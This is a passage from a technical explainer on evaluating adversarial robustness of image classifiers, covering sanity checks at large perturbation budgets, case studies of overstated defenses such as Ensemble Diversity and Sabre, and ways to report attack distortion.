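If an attack leaves 12% accuracy at 64/255, 128/255 and 255/255, the evaluator should check the scoring code first. For each image that the model still classifies correctly, the search for nearby images has already found an input that the model puts in another class. If the code doesn't count that input as a success at the full budget, the fault is in the scoring, the image processing or the treatment of rejected inputs, and changing the attack won't fix it.

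If the code does count it, the next thing to look at is how far the attack moved each surviving image:

| What happened to the image | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| It did not move | The gradient is zero | A loss based on differences between logits |
| It moved much less than the budget allows | The steps are too small or too few | Larger steps, then more of them |
| It moved a long way, but the model still gets it right | The attack is following a poor direction | A targeted attack on each wrong class, and new starting points |

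Targeted attacks can help in the last case because many untargeted attacks only lower the model's confidence in the correct class, while a targeted attack raises its confidence in a particular wrong one. The survivors' classes are another clue. If all the survivors are frogs, the attack may be turning every image into noise that the model labels "frog", which succeeds for the other nine classes but fails for frogs. Targeting any other class should fix this.

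Starting far from the original image tests whether the search method is causing the attack's failures. Besides starting from the nearest images in other classes, Carlini and colleagues suggest random search. The evaluator samples random points at a large distance from the original and, after each success, accepts only points closer to it. They recommend a few hundred thousand samples for each of about a hundred images. If random search succeeds on images where the gradient attack failed, the gradient attack needs repair.

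If the curve for a randomized model levels off below 100%, the evaluator can fix the randomness, as in the earlier check, to see whether it is the main cause. If the attack then reaches 100%, the evaluator can restore the randomness gradually to see where success begins to fall. The evaluator can also run the same attack on a version of the model without the defense. If the curve levels off below 100% there too, the attack itself is probably faulty.

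Once the evaluator has found the fault, they need to recompute the whole curve. Replacing the surviving images with pictures from other classes would bring the last point down to zero, but it would not correct the accuracy at 8/255.

### Repairing an attack on Ensemble Diversity

Tramèr and colleagues' work on a defense called Ensemble Diversity shows how much such repairs can change the result at a small budget. The defense trains several networks together and rewards them for spreading probability differently over the wrong classes, so that one altered image is less likely to fool them all. The original paper reported 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01.

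Tramèr and colleagues saw nothing in the training method that should mask gradients, but two of the published results looked odd. At a budget of 0.02, the defense appeared more robust than a leading adversarially trained model, with 30.4% accuracy against 27.8%. PGD, which starts from a random point, also tended to do worse than a nearly identical attack that starts from the original image. Both attacks took only ten steps, each a tenth of the budget. Those steps can move a pixel by at most the budget, but a random start can leave the pixel up to twice the budget away from the edge of the allowed range it needs to reach. This may explain why random starts did worse, and in any case ten steps were probably too few.

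They then changed the attack one part at a time, using the defense's own code and trained networks:

| Attack at a budget of 0.01 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| As originally reported | 48.4% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| 250 steps, three runs per image | 7% |
| Brendel & Bethge attack added, starting from large perturbations | 5% |
| Brendel & Bethge attack repeated on the surviving images | 0% |

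Running PGD for more than 250 steps made no further difference, so a convergence test on PGD alone would have ended at 10% accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues broke the remaining images with the Brendel & Bethge attack, which starts from a misclassified image far from the original and follows the decision boundary toward the original. They generated the starting points with 20 steps of PGD at a budget of 0.15, fifteen times the one under test. Running the Brendel & Bethge attack for 20 steps reduced accuracy to 5%, and a few repeats reduced it to 0%.

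PGD evidently found errors easily at 0.15, so this defense might well have passed an unbounded test even though its reported accuracy at 0.01 was almost 50 points too high. Even a poor search can find an error far from the original image, where errors are common, but finding the rarer errors close to the original takes a much better search.

### Published tests at large budgets

Several published curves reach zero accuracy. In *Smooth Adversarial Training*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020) checked the convergence of PGD at 4/255 on an ImageNet model, whose accuracy was 43.7% after 10 steps, 42.7% after 50 and 42.3% after 200. Accuracy was more than 25 points lower at 8/255 and zero at 16/255. Addepalli and colleagues plot curves for 1,000 images each from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 that fall steadily to zero under only seven steps of PGD, and they take this as a sign that their defense doesn't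 mask gradients. Their tests with AutoAttack and with 1,000 restarts of a longer PGD attack are better evidence, because they measure accuracy at the budget for which the defense is claimed to be robust.

A defense's accuracy can fall to 0% under one attack but not under another. Zhou and colleagues report a curve on which their defense has 8.12% accuracy at a budget of 64/255 and 0% under an unbounded PGD attack. They print the budget for the unbounded attack as "255/25", presumably a misprint for 255/255. In the same paper, the defense kept 43.17% accuracy under Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack and 10.63% under DDN, another minimum-distance attack. An ordinary adversarially trained model kept only 0.00% and 0.09%, respectively, under those attacks. If Zhou and colleagues set no limit on the ℓ2 distance, their defense's remaining accuracy reflects failed attacks, which a reader could not have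 detected from the PGD result.

In the broadest comparison, *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) ran PGD without a distance limit on 25 CIFAR-10 models, three of them undefended. Accuracy fell to 0% on 24 models and to 4.0% on the other, which used a defense called Adversarial Interpolation. All the accuracies are multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests a test on 200 images, so 4.0% would be eight images.

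Gomes judged six of the 25 models to be masking their gradients, based on several signs together. The unbounded test caught only one of the six. It raised no false alarms among the other 19, as one would expect from a test that a working attack can't fail. Feature Scatter, another of the six, shows how similar a defense that passes can be to one that fails:

| Defense | Clean accuracy | PGD at 8/255 | PGD at 16/255 | PGD without a limit | AutoAttack at 8/255 |
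|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Interpolation | 91.5% | 73.5% | 70.0% | 4.0% | 39.0% |
| Feature Scatter | 87.0% | 67.5% | 61.5% | 0.0% | 39.0% |

PGD overstated the accuracy of both defenses at 8/255 by about 30 points or more. The small drop in accuracy between 8/255 and 16/255 is a better sign of this problem here than the last point on the curve. Doubling the budget lowered Feature Scatter's accuracy under PGD by only 6 points, while the accuracy of a model that Gomes trained on PGD examples at 8/255 fell from 29.5% to 8.0%.

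## What accuracy should be at high distortion

Carlini and colleagues write that accuracy at high distortion should fall to the level of random guessing, which is 10% for ten equally frequent classes. They also write that attacks should eventually reach 100% success, which means 0% accuracy. These statements are consistent because they apply at different budgets. With pixel values from 0 to 1, accuracy cannot be above chance at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5. At a budget of 1, as the previous section showed, it must be zero unless the model assigns every input to the same class.

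### The grey picture

If pixel values range from 0 to 1, every pixel is within 0.5 of mid-grey, so an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 can turn every test image into the same plain grey picture. A deterministic model gives that picture one label, which is wrong for every image from another class. Robust accuracy is therefore at most the share of test images with that label. This limit is 10% on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% on ImageNet, whose validation images are spread evenly over 1,000 classes.

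The evaluator can check this with a single forward pass, so there is little excuse for publishing a curve that breaks the limit. In 8-bit images, half the range is 127.5 brightness steps, so the attacker needs a budget of 128/255 to turn both black and white pixels into the same whole-numbered grey.

Low-contrast images can be turned into a plain shade with a smaller budget. If an image's values run from m to M, the nearest plain picture has the value (m + M)/2 and lies at a distance of (M − m)/2, so an image with values between 0.2 and 0.8 needs a budget of only 0.3. On MNIST, plain grey gives a much tighter limit on accuracy than the search for nearby images of other classes. In a sample of 10,000 digits, Risse and colleagues found no two from different classes closer than 0.88 under ℓ∞, so that search would not lower the limit until the budget was much larger than the one at which plain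 grey reduces it to chance.

The same argument works under ℓ2, but only at very large budgets. Turning any image grey takes an ℓ2 perturbation of at most half the square root of the number of pixel values, or 14 for MNIST and about 28 for CIFAR-10.

### Chance level and zero

The 10% is a ceiling, and a working attack usually pushes accuracy well below it. A model that labels the grey picture "frog" may still misclassify many other pictures within 0.5 of a given frog, and the attacker needs only one of them. Accuracy on the ten example images reaches 0% at 31/255, about a quarter of the way to 0.5.

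Gomes expected PGD without a distance limit to reduce accuracy to 0% because it can set every pixel to 0.5. The expectation was right, but turning every image grey guarantees only that accuracy falls to 10%. The Adversarial Interpolation defense kept 4% accuracy in that test, so it would have passed a check against random guessing. It failed only because an unlimited attack should reduce accuracy to zero.

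Random noise, unlike an attack, should bring accuracy towards chance. Once the noise completely obscures the image, the model's answers no longer depend on the correct class. If the model then answers "frog" 70% of the time and "ship" 30% of the time, it gets 70% of the frogs right, 30% of the ships and none of the other classes, which averages 10% over ten equally frequent classes. Noise may need to be very strong to reduce accuracy to chance. If the evaluator changes each pixel of a black-and-white digit by a random amount of up to 0.5, black pixels stay in the darker half of the range and white ones in the lighter half. Accuracy under noise can therefore stay high at a budget where accuracy under attack cannot exceed chance.

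A model that answers at random has the same ceiling on average. If it labels the grey picture "frog" 60% of the time and "ship" 40%, its expected accuracy on a balanced ten-class test is at most 10%, by the same calculation as for noise. A single run could score slightly higher by chance.

### Unbalanced classes and top-5 accuracy

"Random guessing" is ambiguous when some classes are more common than others. In a medical test set where 90% of the scans are healthy, guessing each class equally often gives 50% accuracy, guessing in proportion to the classes gives 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%, and always answering "healthy" gives 90%. The general ceiling is the share of the largest class, here 90%. Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification*, show for three examples that if the attacker can move all of them to one point, the best classifier always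 predicts the most probable class.

A particular model may have a lower ceiling. If the model labels the grey scan "ill", its accuracy at a budget of 0.5 can be at most 10%. If it labels the scan "healthy", an accuracy of 90% is within the ceiling, but the model may just be answering "healthy" every time. Averaging the accuracy of each class avoids this problem, because the ceiling is then one divided by the number of classes, however unbalanced the test set is.

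ImageNet papers often report top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right class is among the model's five highest-scoring ones. The model gives the grey picture a single list of five classes, so top-5 accuracy can be at most the combined share of images in the five largest classes.

| Test set and measure | Highest possible accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10% |
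| CIFAR-10, top-5 | 50% |
| ImageNet | 0.1% |
| ImageNet, top-5 | 0.5% |
| Two classes with shares of 90% and 10% | 90% |
| The same, averaged over the two classes | 50% |

Top-5 accuracy is also less certain to fall to zero at the full budget. Replacing a picture of a cat with one of a ship causes a top-1 error if the classifier labels the ship correctly, but "cat" may still be among its top five predictions. The attacker needs a valid input for which the top five exclude the original image's class. Such an input is easy to find when there are 1,000 classes, but finding one is much less certain when there are ten.

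### Images that share a point

The grey picture is an extreme case of the previous section's argument about pairs of images. If an attacker can move two images with different correct labels to the same point, a deterministic model must fail on at least one of them. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, derived the tightest limit this argument can give for two classes.

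Suppose a test set has three 3s, called A, B and C, and three 7s, called P, Q and R. Two images conflict if both can be perturbed to the same point within the budget. At some budget, A conflicts with P and Q, and B conflicts with P. The model must make at least as many errors as the largest number of conflicting pairs that can be chosen without using any image twice. Here that number is two (A with Q, and B with P), so accuracy is at most four out of six, or 67%. A classifier that gets only A and P wrong reaches this limit, because every conflict involves one of them. Bhagoji and colleagues prove that a classifier that reaches the limit always exists for two classes, so the limit can't be tightened without restricting the kind of model.

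Bhagoji and colleagues calculated the limit on accuracy for two classes from each of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They took 2,000 training images from each class, marked every pair of images from different classes that were no more than twice the budget apart, and ran a standard matching algorithm on the marked pairs. Under ℓ∞, the limit for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST stayed at almost 100% until the budget reached 0.5, where it fell to 50%. For CIFAR-10, it began to fall only after 0.2, or about 51/255.

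With three or more classes, the choice of distance matters. Under ℓ2, the regions an attacker can reach from three images of different classes can overlap in pairs without all three sharing a point. If the images form a triangle with sides of length 2, a budget of 1 reaches the midpoint of each side but not the centre, which is about 1.15 from each corner. A deterministic model can protect only one of the three images. Dai and colleagues show that a randomized model can get each right half the time by splitting its answer between the two possible classes at each midpoint. (They present the formulas for these cases as losses, but by their own general result they are accuracies.) A randomized model can't do this under ℓ∞. The allowed values of each pixel form an interval, and three intervals that overlap in pairs always have a value in common, so the attacker can build a picture reachable from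 all three images, pixel by pixel.

The distances between real images show how large the budget must be before these limits apply. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between training images with different labels. Half that distance is the smallest budget at which two training images with different labels can be perturbed to the same point.

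| Dataset | Smallest distance | First shared point | Budget usually tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.369 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.106 | 0.031 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.090 | 0.005 |

The SVHN figure leaves out three images, one of which duplicates another image but has a different label. Because the two images are identical, a deterministic model cannot classify both correctly, even at a perturbation budget of 0.

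Yang and colleagues also prove the converse, that a classifier with perfect accuracy on these images exists below the budget in the third column. It gives each input the class of the nearest image. A change smaller than half the gap between classes leaves the altered image closer to its original than to any image in another class. This classifier doesn't help much with new images, because the nearest known image to a new cat may well be a dog. But its existence means that no theorem of this kind can rule out high accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

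Trained models fall far short of what the limits allow. For three CIFAR-10 classes under ℓ2, Dai and colleagues found that an adversarially trained network still got about 60% of the images wrong at a budget where the best possible classifier would make almost no errors. Computing the exact limit for ten classes takes too much computation, but conflicts between pairs of images were nearly enough to determine it at small budgets. At an ℓ2 budget of 3 on CIFAR-10, adding 3 million three-way and 10 million four-way conflicts did not change the computed limit. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) extends the method from the error rate to cross-entropy and other losses, but robustness curves need only the error-rate version.

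Shared points set firm limits on accuracy only at the far right of an ℓ∞ curve. An evaluator can use them to show that an accuracy reported at a budget of 0.5 is impossible, but an accuracy at 8/255 that is 50 points too high will usually pass this check.

### When a late drop is correct

A curve can stay high until just below 0.5 and then collapse without anything being wrong. This happens, for example, with digit images in which every pixel is exactly 0 or 1 and a model that first rounds each pixel to the nearer of the two. At a budget of 0.49, an attack can raise a black pixel to at most 0.49 and lower a white one to no less than 0.51. Rounding restores the original image, so the attack has no effect. Robust accuracy equals clean accuracy at every budget below 0.5, and at 0.5 it falls to chance or lower, by the grey-picture argument.

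Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban (2020), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*, prove a version of this for two classes of random black-and-white images. Each class has a template, and each pixel of an image matches its template with a fixed probability above one half. The best robust classifier rounds the pixels and then picks the closer template. Its error under attack equals its error without attack until the budget reaches half the pixel range, where the error under attack jumps to 50%.

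PGD would give a misleading curve for such a model even though the model is truly robust. Rounding has a gradient of zero, so the attack never moves, and its curve would stay flat past 0.5, where accuracy has to fall. The measured values would be right up to 0.49 and badly wrong after that. The proof justifies the flat part up to 0.49, and the failed attack adds no evidence for it.

Real MNIST digits have grey pixels along the edges of their strokes. At a budget of 0.3, an attacker can push any pixel between 0.2 and 0.8 across the rounding threshold. Rounding still helps a great deal. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, cites a 2017 result in which rounding alone held attack success on MNIST to 13%.

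Models trained on datasets with the same distances between classes can still differ in robustness. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) compares blurred digits with black-and-white ones rescaled to have the same distances between classes. Models were less robust on the blurred digits.

Shaeiri and colleagues also trained networks to withstand very large budgets on ordinary MNIST. Training directly at budgets above about 0.35 failed, but it worked when they started from a network already trained at 0.3, or raised the budget by 0.01 in each pass through the data. These are the accuracies under 200 steps of PGD:

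| Training | No attack | Budget 0.3 | Budget 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At 0.3 | 98% | 91% | 15% |
| At 0.3, then at 0.4 | 98% | 94% | 90% |
| Budget raised gradually to 0.4 | 98% | 95% | 91% |

The second and third networks must lose about 80 points of accuracy between 0.4 and 0.5. Nothing rules out this suspiciously steep drop, since Bhagoji and colleagues' limit for two MNIST classes hardly changes before 0.5. The network trained at 0.3 has a similar drop just beyond its training budget. Shaeiri and colleagues also attacked the network trained at 0.3 and then at 0.4 with 1,000 smaller steps, and then with 2,000 steps that followed the gradient itself instead of its signs. Neither attack made much difference. The 90% is believable, though it is still an upper bound because it was measured with attacks.

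They then did the same with a training budget of 0.5, where they knew that success was impossible. The resulting network seemed to keep 80% accuracy at 0.5 under the kind of attack used in training. The attack with 1,000 smaller steps cut this to 30%, and the one that followed the gradient itself cut it to between 14% and 20%. Even 14% is too high, because replacing every image with the same grey picture would cut accuracy to at most 11.35%, the share of the MNIST test set in its largest class, the digit 1. The best of these attacks therefore still missed images that could have been broken. The network had learned to defeat the attack it was trained on. Without the result at 0.5, a reader would have had no simple way to tell this network's 80% from the other network's 90%.

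### The error-correcting-code defense

In 2019 Verma and Swami proposed a defense based on the codes that protect data against transmission errors. Each class gets a codeword, a string of zeros and ones, and a separate network predicts each digit. The model then chooses the class whose codeword is closest to the networks' combined output. If the codewords differ in many places, an attacker has to fool several networks at once to change the answer. *Contrastive ECOC* (2025) is a recent defense built on this idea.

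Verma and Swami reported 57% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031. They also plotted accuracy against the budget, and took its quick drop towards zero as "crucial evidence" of real robustness, though the curve still showed nearly 40% at 0.5. Tramèr and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from the same curve. A budget of 0.5 is enough to turn every image into the same grey picture, which with ten classes leaves accuracy at about 10% at most. So for at least 29 or so of every 100 test images, the attack failed where the grey picture would have succeeded.

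The likely cause was in the code. Each network's output passed through a sigmoid, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The program then took a logarithm, applied a softmax to turn the results into probabilities, and took another logarithm to compute the cross-entropy loss. This chain is numerically unstable, and Tramèr and colleagues suspected that it kept the attack from getting a useful gradient, as rounding did in the ballot networks.

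They repaired the attack without changing the trained networks. They removed the sigmoids and the first logarithm, and replaced cross-entropy with a loss based on the difference between logits. This brought CIFAR-10 accuracy at 0.031 below 20%. They then targeted each of the nine wrong classes, ran each attack from five random starts, and counted an image as broken if any step fooled the model, which reduced accuracy to below 5%. The reported accuracy at 0.031 had been more than 50 points too high. The clue was the accuracy at a budget sixteen times larger, which nobody would defend as a practical threat.

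### Sabre

The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference, accepted a defense called Sabre for its 2024 meeting. Sabre cleans each input before passing it to an adversarially trained network. Its creators claimed it cut the success rate of the best attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 from 29% to 11%.

Carlini pointed to two results that no correct evaluation could produce. In one figure, Sabre had about 92.66% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5. (Carlini had the language model GPT-4 read the value off the plot and then checked its answer.) The other was a table for Speech Commands, a set of recorded words:

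| Attack | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 83.57% |
| One step | 91.21% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 95.40% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 95.68% |

Accuracy under the best attack can't be higher than accuracy without an attack, because the attacker can always leave the input unchanged. Here the attack was correcting the model's mistakes, and running it for more steps corrected more of them.

The cause was one line of code that applied backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), a technique for attacking models that contain a step with no usable gradient. BPDA runs the real step when classifying but replaces its gradient with that of a simpler step, in this case one that returns its input unchanged. Sabre's cleaning step already had a usable gradient, so the substitution discarded information that the attack could have used. When Carlini removed the substitution, accuracy on MNIST at a budget of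 0.3 fell below 5% with the original seven attack steps and to 0% with 100. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 also fell to 0%.

Sabre's creators released three revised versions, and Carlini broke each with a small edit:

- The second version rounded the pixels with a function meant to have a usable gradient. The gradient pointed away from the adversarial examples almost everywhere. This time BPDA was the right tool, and adding it raised attack success on CIFAR-10 to 100%.
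- The third version rounded inputs to eight levels, which made the gradient exactly zero, and seemed to keep 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Skipping the rounding during the attack, and restoring it for the final test, brought accuracy to 0%.
- On the fourth version, PGD raised accuracy to 100%. Carlini reversed the direction of the steps, and accuracy fell to 4%.

On MNIST, the second version rounded every pixel to 0 or 1, and attacks succeeded on only 21% of images. This robustness was real, but it came from the thresholding described above. With rounding alone, attacks had succeeded on only 13% of images. When Carlini rounded to one decimal place instead, attack success rose to 100%.

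### When the change alters the true class

A robustness curve measures accuracy against the original image's label, however much the attacker has changed the image. This is reasonable at small budgets. Carlini and colleagues note that the usual definition of an adversarial example assumes that small changes don't change the true class. That assumption fails at large budgets. A plain grey picture has no correct class, and if the attacker redraws a cat as a ship, the answer "ship" still counts as an error.

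The budget at which this happens depends on the data. Carlini and colleagues write, as guidance and without measurements, that people can often still read an MNIST digit under noise of up to 0.3, while noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognizable. An attack can change what a picture shows at a much smaller budget than noise needs to make it unrecognizable. Addepalli and colleagues judged that changes of 32/255 (about 0.125) often alter the class a person would choose on CIFAR-10. That is well below 0.212, the smallest distance Yang and colleagues found between training images of different classes. A smaller change can be enough because an altered image can look like a ship without matching any ship in the dataset.

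People's answers also depend on how long they can look at an image. Carlini and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which some adversarial examples seemed to fool people who had limited viewing time. An evaluator who wants to measure the distortion at which the true class changes should therefore let people look as long as they like. Showing them unaltered images as well would reveal how often they disagree with the dataset's labels even without distortion.

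Once the true class starts to change, low accuracy is no longer a fault. Even a classifier that agreed perfectly with people would fall to chance or below at a budget of 0.5. High accuracy may then be a sign that the model ignores meaningful changes. Suppose an attacker with a budget of 0.45 adds dark grey strokes to a black-and-white 3 so that it looks like an 8. Many people would read the result as an 8, but the thresholding model erases the strokes and outputs "3", which is scored as correct. The model's flat curve up to 0.5 accurately describes its robustness to ℓ∞ changes, but over the last part of that range it may partly reflect a failure to respond to changes that people can see.

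An evaluator can deal with this by marking on the axis the budget at which people start to label altered images differently. Robustness claims should cover only budgets up to that mark. Runs at larger budgets are still needed to test the attack, because the limits at 0.5 and 1 hold regardless of how the images look.

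## Reporting distortion when the attack has no limit

An attack with no limit on distortion should break every image, so evaluators learn almost nothing about the model from its success rate. On the ten example images, a perfect attack and one whose distances are 1.5 times too large both reach 100%, and they differ only in how far they move each image. Carlini and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to report distortion, preferably as the full curve. For a single number, they suggest the mean or median distance. An evaluator can also state a threshold and count any adversarial example beyond it as a failed attack.

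The success rate is still worth reporting because it tests the attack itself. *AttackBench* records it for this reason, and one library's implementation of the Brendel & Bethge attack succeeded on only 38% of CIFAR-10 images under ℓ1, even with no limit on distance. That implementation averaged 623 forward passes per image but only 36 backward passes, so it probably used most of its queries looking for a starting point.

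A success rate can also be low because the attack requires more than a misclassification. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) ran Carlini and Wagner's attack with a setting that requires the wrong class to outscore the correct class by a large margin. Success on one small ImageNet network fell to nearly 0%, although it was among the most vulnerable networks in the study when measured by distortion.

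### The mean is the area under the curve

In a test on n images, an image with minimum distance d adds a strip of width d and height 1/n to the area under the robustness curve. Adding up the strips gives

area under the curve = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / n = mean minimum distance.

The ten distances add up to 102, so their mean is 10.2, in units of 1/255. This equals the area under the accuracy curve. Accuracy is 90% from budget 0 to 2, 80% from 2 to 3, and so on, so the area is 0.9 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 + … + 0.1 × 11 = 10.2.

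The area under the curve equals the mean distance only if the curve reaches zero. If the axis stops at 16, the area is 8.3, which is the mean after replacing the two largest distances with 16. If the attack fails on even one image, that image's distance is infinite, and so is the mean.

A mean also limits the accuracy at each budget. The curve never rises, so the area under it is at least ε times the accuracy at ε, and

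accuracy at ε ≤ mean distance / ε.

If the mean distortion is 10.2, accuracy at a budget of 31 can be at most 33%. This bound is loose, since the true accuracy is 0%, but readers can use it to check a claim when a paper reports only the mean.

### The median and other quantiles

The median is the budget at which the attack has broken half the images. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, prefer it because outliers barely affect it and it requires no threshold. If the hardest of the nine initially correct example images had a distance of 100 instead of 31, the mean over those nine would rise from 11.3 to 19, while the median would stay at 9. Such skew is common, and *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) uses medians because its distances are strongly skewed.

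Outliers barely affect the median because it does not depend on how far away the harder half of the images are. *AttackBench* objects that the median therefore cannot show whether an attack keeps succeeding at larger budgets. The median also reveals little about the easiest images, which matter most to a defender. An attack with a median distance of 9 could still break 40% of the images at a budget of 1. The distance at which an attack has broken 10% or 25% of the images is closer to a security claim, and the evaluator can read it from the same sorted list.

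With 1,000 randomly chosen images, the 95% confidence interval for the median distance runs from about the 469th to the 532nd smallest distance, whatever the shape of the distribution. The interval for the mean depends on the spread, which a few very large distances can dominate.

### Attacks that give up on the hardest images

Many papers average the distance only over the images that the attack broke. An attack can then look stronger because it failed on images that require large distances, since those images are left out of its average. Suppose one attack finds the true distances for all nine initially correct images (2, 3, 5, 6, 9, 12, 14, 20 and 31), and a second finds the same distances for the first seven but fails on the last two.

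| Summary | First attack | Second attack, successes only | Second attack, failures counted as infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 11.3 | 7.3 | infinite |
| Distance that breaks 25% | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Median | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| Distance that breaks 75% | 14 | 12 | 14 |
| Distance that breaks 90% | 31 | 14 | infinite |
| Broken within 16 | 7 of 9 | 7 of 7 | 7 of 9 |

The second attack is never better than the first, yet its mean distortion over successes is about a third lower. Using the median instead does not help if the failures are still left out. Counting each failure as infinite distortion gives the correct median of 9, and the correct value for every other quantile up to the share of images the attack broke.

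Leaving out failures usually makes the reported distortion too low, because attacks tend to fail on the hardest images. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) compared PGD with an exact method that finds the minimum distance. PGD succeeded less often as that distance grew, and its success rate dropped sharply near the budget the network was trained for.

Reporting the success rate beside the mean at least shows readers what share of the images the mean covers. Carlini and Wagner do this in their comparison of attacks. On ImageNet, the fast gradient sign method had a mean ℓ∞ distance of 0.064 when aiming at a randomly chosen class, but it succeeded on only 2% of 1,000 images, so the mean covers about 20 images, probably among the easiest. *Smooth Adversarial Examples* (2019) calls a mean over successes "conditional average distortion" and reports it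 with the success rate and a curve. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* reports such a mean with robust accuracy at five thresholds.

The mean distances of two attacks are directly comparable if both attacks break every image. Fifty steps of an iterative attack did not achieve this on networks with defensive distillation, so *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) increased the number of steps to 250 on CIFAR and 500 on MNIST, which brought success to 100%. If an attack cannot break every image, the evaluator can compare distances on the images that both attacks broke and report the failures separately. In the example, both attacks have a mean of 7.3 on the seven images they both broke, so they differ only in the two failures.

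### Failures as censored data

*Robustness of Generalized Learning Vector Quantization Models against Adversarial Attacks* (Saralajew, Holdijk and colleagues, 2019) assigns zero distortion to images the model already misclassifies and infinite distortion to images on which the attack fails, as in the robustness curve. Schott and colleagues use the same rule. The median distortion is then infinite if the attack fails on more than half the images, which describes such an attack fairly.

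Statisticians call a value censored when they know only that it lies beyond some limit. Suppose the second attack searched every budget up to 16 on the last two images and failed. Any distance a longer search might have found is above 16, and no two valid images are more than 255 apart. The attack's mean distance would therefore lie between (51 + 2 × 16)/9 = 9.2 and (51 + 2 × 255)/9 = 62.3. The median is still exactly 9, because both missing distances are above it.

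These limits apply only to what this attack would find. The true minimum distances could be smaller.

The Kaplan–Meier estimator, which medical researchers often use for censored survival times, is risky here because it assumes that patients who leave a study early resemble those who stay. An attack that stops at different distances on different images is likely to stop on the hard ones, as the comparison between PGD and the exact method suggests. If the search has the same limit for every image, no estimator is needed, because the measured curve is complete up to that limit.

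Another option is to record a large finite distance as a penalty when an attack fails. *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) describes the rules for a contest between models and attacks at NeurIPS 2018. A model's score was the median, over the test images, of the smallest ℓ2 distance that any of the top five attacks found. An attack's score was its median distance over the images and the top five models. When an attack failed or crashed, the organizers recorded the distance to a uniform grey image, so attackers gained nothing by giving up on hard images. This penalty is realistic because, with 200 classes, plain grey is itself an adversarial example for nearly every image.

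Using a median matters when the penalty is this large. With pixels scaled from 0 to 1, the ℓ2 distance between a grey image and a 64 × 64 colour image can be as high as 55, so a few failures could dominate a mean. *Guessing Smart* (2018), which describes the runner-up among the targeted attacks, confirms that the attack score was a median. But *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), which describes the winning defense, reports a lead of 11.41% in mean ℓ2 distance. If that figure is a mean, a reader cannot tell how much of the lead came from images on which the attacks failed.

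### Images the model already gets wrong

Initial errors can count as zero or stay out of the summary. For the mean, converting between the two is simple:

mean over all images = clean accuracy × mean over initially correct images.

In the example, 0.9 × 11.3 = 10.2. The median has no such formula. Over all ten images, it lies between 6 and 9, where accuracy is 50% (most software would print 7.5). Over the nine initially correct images, it is 9, where accuracy drops below 45%, half the clean accuracy.

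Counting initial errors as zero can rank models differently from leaving them out. Saralajew and colleagues tested two classifiers on MNIST: an ordinary network with 99% clean accuracy, and one with 83% that compares each digit with a single stored prototype per class. With initial errors counted as zero, both had a median ℓ2 distance of 1.5 under the best attack for each image. At that distance the prototype classifier still had 49% accuracy, which is well over half its clean accuracy, so its median over initially correct images must be larger than 1.5. The ordinary network's median would stay at about 1.5 because it had so few initial errors. Leaving out initial errors would therefore rank the less accurate model higher.

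Counting images the model misclassifies without an attack as distance zero matches the robustness curve and suits a comparison of models. But any model with less than 50% clean accuracy then has a median distance of zero, no matter how robust it is on the images it gets right. Excluding the misclassified images suits a comparison of attacks. Carlini and Wagner excluded them on ImageNet because the network misclassified many images before any attack, which would have made the distances look too small.

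### Thresholds

A threshold converts the distances back into a success rate. At a threshold of 16, both attacks in the example break 7 of 9 images. This rate is correct for that budget, though it doesn't show the second attack's failures. It is also one point on the measured curve, so readers can compare it with results from fixed-budget attacks.

The choice of threshold can decide which model looks more robust. Schott and colleagues compared Mądry and colleagues' MNIST model, trained at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, with their own Binary ABS, which rounds pixels to black or white and checks how well a separate model of each digit can reproduce the image. At a threshold of 0.3, Mądry and colleagues' model had the higher accuracy, 88% against 77%, but Binary ABS had the larger median distortion, 0.44 against 0.34. Schott and colleagues note that a threshold of 0.35 would have strongly favored Binary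 ABS. A threshold equal to one model's training budget is especially likely to favor that model.

A threshold near the median distortion works well for comparing attacks. In *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019), which introduced the Brendel & Bethge attack, Brendel, Rauber and colleagues chose each ℓ∞ threshold so that the best attack left about 50% accuracy. At a threshold of 0.33 on Mądry and colleagues' MNIST model, PGD left 60.1% accuracy and the new attack left 49.1%. Thresholds chosen this way would be useless for comparing models, because every model would score about 50%.

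### Published medians

Mądry and colleagues' MNIST model shows how much a median depends on the attack. These are median ℓ2 distances for untargeted attacks on it:

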